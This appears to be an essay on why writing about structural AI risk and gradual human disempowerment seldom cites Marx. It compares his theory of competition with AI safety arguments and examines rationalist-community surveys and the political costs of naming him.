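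Economists and Marxists were arguing about full automation more than a century ago. In 1898 the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev described an economy in which machines make everything, including machines, and showed that the owners could still earn a profit. Suppose that 100 robots become 110 in a year, after replacing any that wear out. If a robot's price is *p*, the rate of profit is

(110*p* – 100*p*) / 100*p* = 10%

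whatever *p* is, and no labour appears in the calculation. Another Russian economist, Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, argued in 1905 that machines could replace every worker but one without disturbing the growth of capital. Rosa Luxemburg, the Polish-German revolutionary, objected that building machines only to build more machines would serve no purpose. That is a fair description of the production web in *TASRA*, and there the lack of a purpose does nothing to stop it.

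A defender of Marx can reply that Dmitriev's robots have no value, because nobody worked to make them. But this is true only by Marx's definition of value, and it doesn't show that the owners would stop building robots. Owners would still need land and energy, and those who reinvested could outbid those who didn't. Marx's account of competition therefore holds without his theory of value, but his expectation that full automation would end capitalism depends on that theory.

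Marx asked what would happen to capital once it hardly needed workers, and he expected a liberation. AI safety researchers who expect a catastrophe have a strong reason to disagree with him, but that doesn't justify ignoring him, since he is an obvious opponent to cite.

### Who loses

In the process Marx describes, some people gain from the start. In the innovator's factory, the labourer works 7½ hours a day to cover his wage and 4½ for the owner, compared with 10 and 2 elsewhere. Marx called this exploitation. Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about humanity as a whole, as though everyone were in the same position.

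Kulveit and colleagues know that the losses may be unequal. They cite Korinek and Stiglitz for the worry that AI will concentrate power in a small group of people, then say that a great deal of power might instead pass to AI systems, at the expense of people in general. Researchers usually cite a theory that covers part of their subject and say what it leaves out, and Kulveit and colleagues could have done the same with Marx.

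In *Capital Vol. III Part III*, Marx says that in good times owners share the "common loot" in proportion to what each has invested. In a crisis, each tries to push the losses onto the others, and competition becomes "a fight among hostile brothers". Owners who hand their decisions to AI could gain at first and lose control later, much as the English landowners in Millidge's example did.

Marx's concept of exploitation doesn't cover people without jobs, because no one is taking their labour. The economist John Roemer, whose book on socialism Alexander reviewed in 2014, had already offered a broader definition in *Analytical Marxism* (1986). He argues that exploitation comes from unequal property, and that the labour market is just one way in which that inequality takes effect. Roughly, a group is exploited if leaving with an equal share of society's productive property would make it better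 off and everyone else worse off. By that test, the 10,000 owners exploit everyone else even if no one else has a job.

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who contributed to the same book, later drew a distinction that is even more useful here. An exploiter needs the people he exploits, so he has some interest in keeping them alive and fit to work. European settlers in North America mostly wanted land and not the labour of the people living on it, and would have been better off if the continent had been empty. Wright's exploiter is held back by what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment, and his settlers are an example of what can happen without it. (Kulveit and colleagues also mention Indigenous peoples in North America, but as an example of cultures that can flourish while remaining marginal.)

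The two theories do differ over class if AI systems end up with the power, because Marx has no category for a non-human owner. Until then, some people would lose power much sooner than others, and a theory of class helps explain who.

### Markets, armies and farms

Marx's laws of competition apply only to capitalism. He criticised David Ricardo's school for treating capitalist production as absolute, when it is "only a historical mode of production" that belongs to a limited epoch. The AI safety argument applies to almost any contest, including contests between states. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind countries that give more power to AI. They cite MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

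An arms race does not require capitalists. The Soviet Union abolished private ownership of industry and still built about 40,000 nuclear warheads, because the United States was building them too. A theory that blamed capital for every arms race would be wrong, and Alexander had a similar reason for not equating Moloch with capitalism.

But a narrower theory can be more exact about where the pressure comes from. A tenant farmer who has to sell crops to pay the rent can't ignore a neighbour's better plough, while a peasant family that owns its land and eats what it grows can. The historian Robert Brenner, in an essay in Roemer's collection, uses this kind of difference to argue that property relations have to change before an economy develops. If he is right, competitive pressure depends on rules that people can change. This is easy to miss in accounts that begin with rats and cancer cells,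 as Alexander's partly does.

The difference in scope is a good reason not to base the whole disempowerment thesis on Marx, but a weaker reason to leave him out of the part about the economy. Kulveit and colleagues already use separate sources for states and for culture, without expecting the sources on one to explain the other.

### Ending the system or aligning it

The two theories differ most visibly in their remedies. Marx complained that under capitalism the connections between industries work as "a blind law", even though the producers could understand them and control them jointly. Joint control would mean ending wage labour and private ownership of factories and machines.

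Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP or how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing the revenue that AI generates, and restricting AI's ownership of assets. They also want faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that could argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because firms gain more by evading a rule the more value it sacrifices, and a country that holds back may become weaker than others. In the long run they hope for "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole civilisation of people and machines serving human values, but they admit that nobody knows how to do this.

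They also have an argument that bears on socialism, although they don't direct it at socialists. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everybody with the proceeds, people become dependent on the state, which no longer depends on their taxes. State ownership of the AI systems would increase that dependence, because a citizen who fell out with the government would have no other source of income.

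Marx was not against smaller remedies. In the 1861–63 manuscripts, he describes a legal limit on the working day as something the state imposed on capital. Such a limit is a form of coordination enforced by a penalty. But he didn't assume that the law would always favor workers. Part of the chapter on the working day in *Capital* is about English laws, from the fourteenth century to the end of the seventeenth, that he says lengthened the working day.

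The more serious problem is who would carry out Marx's remedy. In Roemer's collection, the Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster sets two conditions for a successful socialist revolution. Technology must be advanced enough for socialism to develop it further than capitalism would, and there must be a class both able and willing to make the revolution. He doubts that any country has ever met both conditions at once. Full automation might meet the first but make the second impossible to meet. As *The benevolence of the butcher* points out, workers can't strike by withdrawing labour that no one wants, and a robot army won't hesitate to shoot at a revolt. If that is right, people would have to act while their labour is still needed.

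The same post doubts that giving everyone shares in AI companies would be enough, because shares are "just pieces of paper" if a few people control the machines. It suggests giving each person part of a cryptographic key, so that the AI receives no orders unless enough people consent. This is close to common ownership of the means of production, although the post doesn't use that phrase.

Disagreeing with a remedy rarely stops people from citing the diagnosis. Many people who find Hardin's coercive remedy repugnant still cite his account of the overgrazed pasture.

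### Cohen and Elster on explanation

Finally, the two theories differ in method. Writers on structural AI risk usually want to explain outcomes by individual choices, whereas Marx often writes as if capital or history had purposes of its own. *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*, by Levine, Sober and Wright, describes a near consensus that Marxism differs from its rivals in method. A group known as the analytical Marxists rejected that view. The group's best-known debate was between Elster and the philosopher G. A. Cohen.

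Marx says that a society's productive forces (its tools, skills and knowledge) explain its economic structure (who controls labour and the means of production). But he also says that the structure affects the forces, as when capitalism speeds up invention. In a 1978 book, Cohen tried to reconcile these claims by reading Marx as giving functional explanations, which explain a thing by the effects it tends to have. For example, birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. More precisely, an event *e* happens because the situation is such that *e* would bring about some effect *f*. On this reading, capitalism arose because, at that level of technology, it was the structure that would develop technology further.

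Cohen acknowledged that this kind of explanation is easy to abuse. He imagined ten communities that will each fall apart without a religion. A prophet visits all ten, but only one accepts his teaching, because its people like his looks, and only that one survives. That community has the religion it needed, but the need does not explain why it has one.

Elster thought that Marxists made this mistake constantly. *Theory and Society* published his attack with a reply by Cohen in 1982 (volume 11, issue 4), and Elster extended it in an essay for Roemer's collection. One of his examples is the hostility between English and Irish workers in Marx's time, which weakened both groups. Marx wrote that the ruling classes kept it alive artificially. Elster replied that they profited from the hostility but had not created it, because English workers who felt dominated had their own reasons for wanting someone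 to look down on. He argued that capital could not have arranged it, because "capital" is only shorthand for many individual capitalists and has no "eyes that see and hands that move".

Natural selection explains why useful features spread among animals, but Elster doubted that the same explanation works for societies, where conditions usually change before institutions adapt to them. He also pointed out that capitalism seems to have arisen only once, so there are no other cases to test Cohen's law against.

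Cohen answered that people can know that one thing explains another without knowing how. Someone who has never heard of oxygen still knows that a match lit because somebody struck it. The two men disagreed about whether an event counts as explained before anyone has found the mechanism. But according to Roemer, they agreed that historical change should rest on the rational behaviour of individuals. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) quotes a footnote by Cohen that supports this. In so far as the socialist revolution is inevitable, he wrote, it is so because of what people, "being rational, are bound to do".

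Elster's position is stronger in practice, because requiring mechanisms excludes the bad explanations that Cohen himself complained about. But this requirement need not exclude all functional explanations. Schwartz (2022) argues in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism* that Elster's own view of mechanisms provides a better defense of such explanations than Cohen's appeal to laws.

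Cohen did suggest some mechanisms. Suppose that factories in some industry are growing, and that large factories are cheaper to run. The managers may be expanding because they know about the savings. Or they may not know, and some may expand only for prestige, but if competition ruins the firms that stayed small, the average factory still grows because large factories are cheaper. Cohen called this second version "Darwinian". Hendrycks makes essentially the same argument about AI systems, and Critch's robust agent-agnostic process also reaches its result whatever the participants intend. Elster's doubt about the speed of change applies to both, but it may have less force for AI, since companies can copy a successful model much faster than a society can change its institutions.

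In place of functional explanation, Elster recommended game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another. He applied it to the question of why workers join a union when they could free-ride on its members. As a single decision this is a prisoner's dilemma, and a selfish worker stays out. Elster saw three ways in which unions might still form:

- The workers expect to deal with one another for years, so cheating now would cost them cooperation later.
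- They come to care about one another, and each is then willing to join provided the others do.
- They are not fully rational, and may for instance feel that by joining they somehow make it more likely that others will.

This goes some way towards answering Olson's objection to Marx's theory of class.

Game theory does not support every Marxist argument. Some Marxists held that when wages rise, inventions save labour because capital needs them to. Elster found no reason for an individual firm to prefer saving labour over saving anything else that costs the same. A firm that expects wages to keep rising would have a reason, but if every firm acted on that expectation, wages would stop rising and the reason would disappear. AI safety writers avoid this difficulty as long as they claim only that firms will use AI where it is cheaper than labour.

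Marx's example of the 12 articles passes Elster's test as written. It shows what the innovator gains and what a rival loses by not copying him, and it relies on no purpose beyond each owner's wish to make money. So the part of Marx that most resembles the AI safety argument already had microfoundations in 1867.

Other Marxists thought the translation lost too much. Mandel (1989), in *How To Make No Sense of Marx*, disputed Elster's claim that Marx favored explaining society through individuals. Spectre's *Dilemmas of Analytical Marxism* (2023) calls that principle a dogma. In The New York Review of Books, a reviewer of Elster's *Making Sense of Marx* found it hard to say what would be left of Marxism that was both true and important.

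Still, Cambridge University Press was publishing game-theoretic versions of Marx's ideas by the mid-1980s, so method is not a good reason to leave him out. But translating Marx into game theory may have made him easier to leave out. Elster concluded that there is "no specifically Marxist form of explanation". Roemer wrote that his colleagues mostly did not worry about what Marx had said, and that he wasn't sure their work should be called Marxist. Researchers who had learnt game theory from economists would have even less reason to use Marx's name.

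## Marx's political associations among rationalists

A researcher who could use Marx's argument may still not want to cite him, because many readers infer a writer's politics from a mention of Marx and react to that before they reach the argument. In the rationalist community, the readers and writers around LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blogs, these political associations could have kept Marx out of discussions without anyone deciding to exclude him.

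### The norm against political examples

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, gave the community its best-known rule about politics in a 2007 essay, "Politics is the Mind-Killer". He argued that people treat political arguments as soldiers. They feel they have to support all of their own side's arguments and attack all of the other side's, because conceding a point seems like treason. Even someone who reasons carefully about physics may stop doing so when discussing taxes.

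One of Yudkowsky's examples was a puzzle from AI research about what to conclude when two rules conflict. Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so was he a pacifist? Yudkowsky thought that using Nixon added nothing to the logic, distracted readers, and made Republicans feel unwelcome in the field. He didn't ask for politics to disappear from the site, but he advised writers to take their examples from outside current politics. If the point was political, he suggested using something as remote as Louis XVI and the French Revolution.

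The rule is about how readers react, and people still quarrel over Marx, so it discourages citing him even though its wording would allow a potters' petition from 1863, which is almost as remote as Louis XVI. A rationalist who has no objection to Marx might still explain ruinous competition with Alexander's fish farms, which serve the argument just as well, to avoid an argument about Stalin in the comments.

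Voting on LessWrong can enforce the norm. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, votes from established members count for more, and posts with low scores soon drop out of sight. The site also limits how often members with poor scores can post. Voters don't have to give a reason, so an unsuccessful writer has to guess at one and can easily blame a political word in the title. Some writers will then avoid the word and others will leave the site, so newcomers will find few posts that use it and conclude that it doesn't belong there.

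Self-censorship is hard to observe, because a paragraph that someone decided not to write leaves no trace. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, 204 people answered a question about speaking the truth against social pressure. About 36% felt very comfortable doing it, 50% somewhat comfortable, and 14% not at all comfortable. The organiser didn't believe these figures, and people who pride themselves on honesty may well overrate their courage. Even so, nearly two-thirds admitted to at least some discomfort.

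### What readers say about their politics

In three LessWrong surveys, people chose the political label that fitted them best. The 2022 figures come from *2022 Survey Results*, and LessWrong's *Surveys* page dates the 2023 results to February 2024.

| Label | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 27.3% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Libertarian | 33.9% | 25.2% | 27.5% |
| Social democrat | 16.4% | 22.3% | 17.8% |
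| Socialist | 6.7% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Communist | not listed | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Reactionary | 1.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Number of answers | 165 | 493 | 258 |

The changes from year to year don't mean much. In 2022 respondents could write in their own label, and the organiser suspected that this had drawn votes away from "liberal". Once the option was gone, "liberal" became the most common answer. Only seven respondents identified as socialist in 2024.

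Liberals and social democrats made up more than half of respondents in both 2023 and 2024, while only 2% called themselves conservative in 2023. Right-wing readers are therefore too few to have kept Marx out of the discussion by themselves, although libertarians are a large minority. The share of communists probably understates how many readers take Marx seriously, because someone can accept much of his economics without wanting communism.

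With so few socialists, their absence from a small literature could be chance. Socialists and communists together made up 7.5% of the respondents in 2023. If twenty authors on structural AI risk were a random draw from that group, the probability of finding no socialist or communist among them would be

0.925²⁰ ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. For communists alone it would be nearly four in five. Real authors are not a random draw. They recruit friends and colleagues who tend to think as they do, which makes it more likely that a small group contains no socialists.

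The scarcity of Marxists among rationalists is not enough to explain the missing citations, because people who aren't socialists also cite Marx. Mancur Olson and Kenneth Waltz, neither of them a Marxist, discussed Marxist theories at length in order to reject them. A community with few Marxists could still have produced many critics who named Marx. Some rationalists, including Scott Alexander, have criticized him, but only on blogs.

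Education may matter more than political labels. In the 2023 survey, 56.5% of respondents worked or studied in computing, and 2.1% chose "other social science", the category that would include sociology. Few of them would have had to read Marx for a degree. The community's left-leaning politics and mostly computing background are consistent with the idea that its members omit Marx because of what they studied.

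Neighbouring communities have similar politics. In the 2024 survey of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's current blog, nearly 70% of respondents placed themselves left of centre. Those who identified with LessWrong leaned slightly further left than the rest. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, about 70% were on the left, 11.9% in the centre, 4.5% on the right and 7.3% libertarian. The questions differ, but libertarians seem to be much rarer among effective altruists than on LessWrong. If libertarian readers were the main obstacle to citing Marx, he should appear more often in writing for effective altruists than on LessWrong. A count of forum posts could test this.

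### Communists, reactionaries and an unsigned argument

The 2024 LessWrong survey asked respondents which political identity they found hardest to empathise with. Of 215 answers, 48 named communists and 47 named reactionaries, while only four named libertarians and two named social democrats. These readers seem to find communism about as alien as opposition to democracy. But the question was about people rather than theories, and most respondents picked some other group.

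The 2023 survey happened to include a statement close to Marx's coercive laws of competition, without mentioning him. The statement was that companies focused on profit buy up companies that try to pay workers more, and then reduce the wages. The 373 people who rated it gave it an average of 3.3, on what looks like a five-point scale where 5 means full agreement. Respondents gave an average of only 2.0 to the claim that the government knows well how to balance costs and benefits. So they did not reject an anti-capitalist claim when it was unlabeled, though they weren't enthusiastic about it.

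If Marx's political associations put readers off, the same argument should do worse with his name attached, but the survey didn't include such a version. A proper test would be easy to run. John Stuart Mill's passage on the nine-hour day, which Alexander quoted in 2014, makes an argument that Marx could have made. Half of the readers could rate it under Mill's name and half under Marx's.

Surveys also cover readers who don't write, and about 59% of the respondents in 2024 had never published a post on LessWrong. Writers judge their audience mostly by the people who comment, who may be unusual. Alexander's comment sections on Astral Codex Ten had seemed full of people demanding harsher punishment for crime, but *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports that 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first offence of shoplifting. A writer could misjudge readers' feelings about Marx in the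 same way and leave him out to please people who wouldn't have minded.

### The newcomer who blamed capitalism

In early 2025, *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, by A. Nobody, argued that AI with human-level abilities in every domain would escape human control. The author later summed up the reason as competition, since anyone who slows down to make AI safe will lose to someone who doesn't. LessWrong readers downvoted the author's posts. The author, who was new to the site, then wrote another post accusing the community of dismissing arguments it hadn't read.

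Several commenters tried to explain the votes. One thought the thesis was mainstream on LessWrong, and guessed that Yudkowsky himself believed capitalism would lead people to build an AI that kills everyone. In this commenter's view, readers saw no use in dwelling on capitalism because nobody knows how to get rid of it, and many probably voted against the post as soon as they recognised it as political. Another reader agreed with most of the essay but couldn't tell what to do with it, since ending capitalism was unrealistic and other systems had the same problem.

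A harsher commenter blamed short-sighted competition in general, or Moloch. The commenter argued that socialist states and a communist world government would have the same problem, because researchers and leaders would still compete for resources and prestige. In the commenter's view, focusing on capitalism made the author look like an ideologue who wanted to use AI risk for another cause. Someone else linked to "Meditations on Moloch" and said the community had described the problem many times before. Another reply suggested that "capitalism" was the closest word the author knew, and that better ones existed.

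The author conceded that capitalism was only the most efficient form of competition and that socialist countries could have built the same AI more slowly. In another thread, the author called the word part of "a catchy title". The remaining disagreement was over how strong the conclusion should be. Alexander had described how competition makes things worse, but nobody thought it made safe AI impossible.

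Political coding may explain why readers admired the argument when Alexander called the problem Moloch but voted it down when a newcomer called it capitalism. However, the newcomer's essays also differed from Alexander's in many other ways. One reader put their length at thirty pages, and the main essay ended with a conversation with a chatbot, which several people disliked. The author was also unknown and claimed near certainty.

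Commenters also objected to the argument itself, for reasons that had little to do with the reputation of capitalism. One pointed out that companies have strong commercial reasons to want AI they can control. Another said that no company would knowingly join a race that kills the winner, so companies that do race must not believe it will kill them, and showing them their mistake might end the race. The author answered that the incentives would remain whatever people called the race.

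The commenters were individuals guessing at the motives of people who had voted without giving reasons, and some admitted to having read little or none of the essay. Scores on LessWrong can also be erratic. One commenter recalled that a post about whether people are enslaving AIs had sunk to −46, but that readers liked a later post by its author in the same vein. Still, the suspicion that the essay's author was an ideologue goes beyond a complaint about an imprecise word, and it came from someone who was otherwise explaining the community's standards. It is decent evidence that "capitalism" is politically charged there, but weaker evidence about Marx, since the dispute was not about him.

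In July 2025, funnyfranco (2025), in *Driven to Extinction*, announced a book based on the series, subtitled "Capitalism, Competition, and the Upcoming AGI Catastrophe". On LessWrong, *Driven to Extinction*, a post with a sample chapter, had the subtitle "The Terminal Logic of Superintelligence". The chapter begins almost exactly as the original essay did, but its title refers to "competitive engines" where the essay's had "capitalism". funnyfranco may have made this change because of the votes on the essay, or because the commenters had persuaded them that "competition" was the more accurate word.

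### Economics as a right-wing subject

In a separate LessWrong thread, one user thought it a pity that so few economically left-wing thinkers had taken up Yudkowsky's ideas about AI. The user thought Marx's theory of history was a natural match for those ideas, because it explains the rise and fall of forms of society by whether they advance or hold back human productive power. The user suspected that the site's enthusiasm for capitalism had put left-wing thinkers off, but left open whether that enthusiasm was mistaken.

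The same user had considered blaming "capital and capitalism" for the danger from AI, instead of AI companies and researchers, but mostly avoided saying so because Soviet or Chinese institutions didn't seem to do any better. People rarely explain why they leave out the word "capitalism". This user's reason was a disagreement over theory, and the user didn't mention what other readers might think. The user also wanted to talk to some Marxists about it but hadn't got round to it.

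One commenter replied that, in their experience, people on the left see understanding economics as a sign of being right-wing. They said many on the left would call a video propaganda even if it only explained supply and demand and gave no opinion on what anyone should do. They added that this might only be true of the people they knew.

Left-wing economists don't all hear "incentives" as a right-wing word, as John Roemer's work shows, but many non-economists on the left may react that way to LessWrong, where people constantly talk about incentives and markets. If they do, and rationalists hear "capital" as a left-wing word, few people will learn both vocabularies well enough to notice that the arguments overlap. These associations could keep Marx out of rationalist discussions even if rationalists were never hostile to him, because the people most likely to bring him up would already have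 gone elsewhere.

Replies to a post about Marx, automation and AI provide more direct evidence. One reader said that LessWrong had an unjustified "allergy" to everything Marx represented, including armchair philosophy and socialist theory. Someone replied that Marx had been far too optimistic about economic planning, and quoted Alexander's 2014 review of Peter Singer's book on Marx. The conversation had moved directly from automation to the failures of communism, as we would expect if Marx is politically coded. However, the post had mentioned Marx's hopes for a future utopia, so planning was relevant. The quotation also shows how readers can use a blog review of a short introduction in place of Marx's own work.

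### Land, Moldbug and other right-wing writers

Rationalists have discussed far-right writers openly, so a general avoidance of political names doesn't explain why they rarely cite Marx. Nick Land appears in "Meditations on Moloch", and rationalists spent years discussing Mencius Moldbug, the pen name of the programmer Curtis Yarvin, who wanted to replace democracy with a state run like a company. Robin Hanson debated him in public in 2010. In 2013 Alexander published a long and deliberately sympathetic summary of the neoreactionary philosophy that Moldbug had inspired, followed by a longer rebuttal. A LessWrong user remembers a fair amount of discussion of Moldbug on that site.

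Communists and reactionaries were equally rare among respondents to the LessWrong surveys, with six of each in 2023 and three of each in 2024. Respondents also found the two almost equally hard to empathise with. These surveys came a decade after Alexander's essays on neoreaction, so the balance may have been different when he wrote them. Even so, the community discussed Moldbug so much that it is hard to argue Marx was too controversial to mention.

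The political coding could be one-sided. In another discussion, a community member described a small shift to the right, with more links to right-wing writers and something like a culture of silence around some left-wing topics. Others were not persuaded. One had looked at several years of surveys and found the share of liberals roughly constant. Another said that even a rise in right-wing members from 15% to 20% over ten years would be too small to need an explanation. None of them had measured how often people avoided a topic.

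Novelty is a simpler explanation for the attention to Moldbug. In 2013, few readers had met an educated person who wanted to abolish democracy, and refuting one was an interesting exercise. Most readers had heard of Marx at school and thought they knew roughly what he had said and how his ideas had turned out, as Alexander did before he read Singer. People seldom look up an author they think they already understand.

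Status also seems to matter. Alexander reviewed three books on Marx and socialism in the autumn of 2014 with no visible damage to his standing, but he already had a large audience that trusted him. The newcomer of 2025 had no such audience, and readers judged the essays by their titles. These two cases suggest that an association with Marx counts most against people who are new to the community, and much less against the established researchers who write its best-known papers. But those researchers also write for officials, funders and economists, who don't share the rationalists' taste for debating unorthodox views.

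## What citing Marx would cost with policymakers, funders and economists

Researchers who study structural AI risk want governments to regulate AI companies, and some also want taxes on AI or limits on what AI systems may own. To get these policies adopted, they have to persuade people outside the AI safety community. An author who thinks well of *Capital* might still not cite it, because a senator's aide or a grant officer could stop reading on seeing Marx's name.

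Suppose 1,000 officials read the paper, and a reference to Marx puts off 20 of them and makes 5 more interested. That is a small loss, but leaving out one reference among seventy has no downside, since few reviewers would ask for it. Even a slight risk therefore makes the omission sensible. But evidence that the risk exists does little to show that any author acted on it, because an author who never thought of Marx would produce the same reference list.

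| Reader | What a citation of Marx might suggest | What it might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Republican legislator | The author wants socialism | Almost nothing |
| Democratic legislator | Opponents will have an easy line of attack | Some interest on the left of the party |
| AI company | The author objects to profit, so no safety measure will be enough | Very little |
| Donor | The grant could cause political trouble | Perhaps some credit for wide reading |
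| Economist | The author learnt economics outside the mainstream | Credit from the few who study the history of economics |

Most of these entries are guesses. The evidence is good for economists and plentiful for politicians, but thin for companies and donors.

### Marxism as an accusation

In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay defending AI on the website of his firm, a16z. The fourth of the five supposed dangers he discusses is that the owners of AI will take all the wealth. He calls this "a central claim of Marxism" and concludes that "Marx was wrong then, and he's wrong now." This passage is about inequality, and he argues separately against the fear that AI will kill everyone.

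Andreessen argues that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible, as Tesla did when it moved from expensive sports cars to cheaper models. But this assumes that customers still have incomes, which proponents of the disempowerment thesis doubt. Andreessen also expects full automation to cut the prices of existing goods and services to almost zero. That is harder to believe of land and energy, for which Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems might outbid people.

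Andreessen brought up Marx without needing a citation to prompt him. According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), he had the ear of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was about to appear at Schumer's forum on AI. Andreessen's essay ends by calling Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk, and blames the Communist Party for China's plans. A lobbyist could easily make the same charge against a paper that cited Marx and asked American companies to slow down.

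Republicans in Congress have used the label even more loosely. In October 2024, Ted Cruz's Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee reported on 32,198 grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research. They listed 3,483 of the grants, worth over $2 billion, as promoting diversity programmes or "neo-Marxist perspectives about enduring class struggle". They had searched the grant descriptions for 699 terms, including "women" and "Hispanic culture", as ProPublica reported. The terms also included "inequality", "institutional" and "systemic", but not "Marx", "capitalism" or "class struggle".

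Scientists could evidently be called neo-Marxist without having mentioned Marx. The staff dropped grants with only a single match and read more than 1,400 of the rest individually, yet they kept one that had paid for middle-school pupils to host a live broadcast of a solar eclipse (Michigan Public, 2025). *Gradual Disempowerment* has the word "systemic" in its subtitle, but one such match would not have put a grant on the list.

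The list may have led the NSF to cancel grants. Education Week (2025) reported that the NSF had cancelled many grants by May 2025, and that slightly more than half of them were on the list. That overlap doesn't prove that the list was the cause, since the Trump administration was cutting diversity programmes anyway. A White House budget memo of 27 January 2025 (The American Presidency Project) described advancing "Marxist equity" as a waste of money. Two days later, Indiana University (2025) told its researchers that the White House had withdrawn the memo, but that agencies would go on reviewing existing grants.

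In *The Road to MechaHitler*, the economist and columnist Krugman complains that American conservatives now routinely call anyone to their left a Marxist or a communist. Krugman fiercely opposes them, but he quotes Vice President JD Vance telling a Bitcoin audience that some people call AI a communist technology. Vance thought this was overstated but had "a fundamental element of truth".

If politicians use the word this freely, an author gains less by avoiding Marx, because the accusation may come anyway. But citing *Capital* gives the accuser something to quote, and an aide who has never read the paper can find the citation with a search.

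Donors have a newer reason to be careful. The White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), a presidential memorandum issued that September, lists "anti-capitalism" among the common threads of violent movements and orders investigators to look into people and institutions that fund political violence. A grant for a paper on AI and competition does not fund violence, but a foundation's lawyers may prefer not to have to explain the difference. The Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum* explains to grant-makers both the order and the attorney general's guidance of December 2025. Much of the money for AI safety comes from people who got rich in technology, such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They have funded plenty of work that criticises AI companies, so one shouldn't assume they would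 object to Marx.

Most of these events came too late to explain the missing citations. The article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe appeared in 2019 and *TASRA* in 2023, while *Gradual Disempowerment* came out in the same week as the budget memo. "Marxist" was an insult in American politics long before these events. But if authors had been responding to a growing danger, some earlier papers would probably cite Marx and later ones would not. Neither of the papers whose reference lists were fully searched cites him, and one of them dates from 2023.

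Democrats' views on socialism are harder to judge. In November 2025, the House of Representatives passed *Denouncing the horrors of socialism* (2025), a resolution against "socialism in all its forms", by 285 votes to 98. All 199 Republicans who voted supported it. Democrats split, with 86 in favour, 98 against and two voting "present", according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of November 21, 2025* (2025). In *McCollum Vote on H.Con.Res 58, Denouncing the Horrors of Socialism* (2025), Betty McCollum, a Minnesota Democrat who voted against the resolution, objected that its wording condemned mainstream socialist parties in allied countries such as Denmark and France.

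Only eight Democrats supported a later resolution, which passed by 220 votes to 192, the Washington Examiner reported in *Eight House Democrats vote to condemn and denounce socialism and the DSA*. That resolution also condemned the Democratic Socialists of America, which has members in the party, so the two votes don't measure the same thing. They do suggest that citing Marx would hurt an author more with Republicans than with Democrats, so an author who needs support from both parties has to write with Republicans in mind.

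### What a name does to economists

In an experiment reported in *Who said or what said* (Javdani and Chang, 2023), 2,425 economists in 19 countries rated their agreement with 15 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of the statements came from well-known mainstream economists. Some participants saw a mainstream name on a statement, while others saw the name of someone further from the mainstream. Participants didn't know that the names were assigned at random. One might see a statement attributed to Friedrich Hayek, and another might see the same statement attributed to Sigmund Freud. A further group saw no names. Marx and Engels were among the sources.

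Economists' agreement averaged 3.6 when a claim carried a mainstream name. A less mainstream name lowered the average by 0.26 points, as if about one economist in four had moved down a step, say from "agree" to "neutral". The drop varied greatly with the economists' politics, from about 0.05 points on the far left to about 0.42 on the far right. Yet 82% of the participants said people should judge a claim only by its content.

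A busy economist may reasonably trust a statement more if a respected colleague made it. Javdani and Chang answer that if names simply indicated quality, they would affect economists on the left and right equally. This reply is good but incomplete, because economists with different politics may sincerely disagree about whose work is reliable. Either way, an author who attributes an argument to Marx should expect some economists to like it less. One reference in a list of seventy would presumably matter much less than a name printed beside the claim.

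Removing the name lowered agreement by 0.41 points, more than attaching a less mainstream name did. Participants in that group knew that the researchers had withheld the names so that they would judge the content alone, which may have made them more critical. But taken at face value, the result means that an author gains nothing with economists by deleting Marx and leaving the argument without a source, and would do better to cite a mainstream economist in his place.

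*Gradual Disempowerment* only partly fits this advice. It cites economists such as Kaldor, Korinek and Stiglitz, but gives no source for its claim about competition between firms, the one closest to Marx. Authors choosing references to win over economists would have wanted a respectable source for that claim, and could have found one in any textbook on competition.

### Advice to stay bipartisan

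People in AI safety advise one another about political appearances. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a LessWrong post written during Donald Trump's second term, imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth. She warns Congress, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform, and her audience starts to wonder whether the asteroid is real. The post warns that people are beginning to see AI safety as "kind of left-coded", and points to climate change, which became a partisan issue even though its campaigners spoke of saving the planet for everyone.

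It recommends that organisations take no position on anything except AI, that people in public roles keep their other causes to themselves, and that the movement cultivate supporters in both parties. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly suggests annual bipartisan briefings for politicians.

The advice against second causes may not apply to Marx. It treats AI safety as political and is only against politics that the cause doesn't need, such as opinions on immigration or the Middle East. Marx's theory of how competition drives firms to automate is clearly relevant to AI. But his name also calls to mind revolution, the Soviet Union and the abolition of private property, which an author would then have to disown. Someone who followed the advice would probably use the theory without citing him.

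One commenter thought the caution had already gone too far. The commenter argued that people worried about AI had been "allergic to the left" and had therefore joined AI companies without enough suspicion of the profit motive, and wanted the movement to worry more about AI that serves a powerful few. Another reader replied that much of the left regards AI as a scam, so the allies would disagree about the basic premise. Citing Marx might help with readers like the first commenter, but if the reply is right, many others on the left would need convincing about AI before they cared whether a paper cited Marx.

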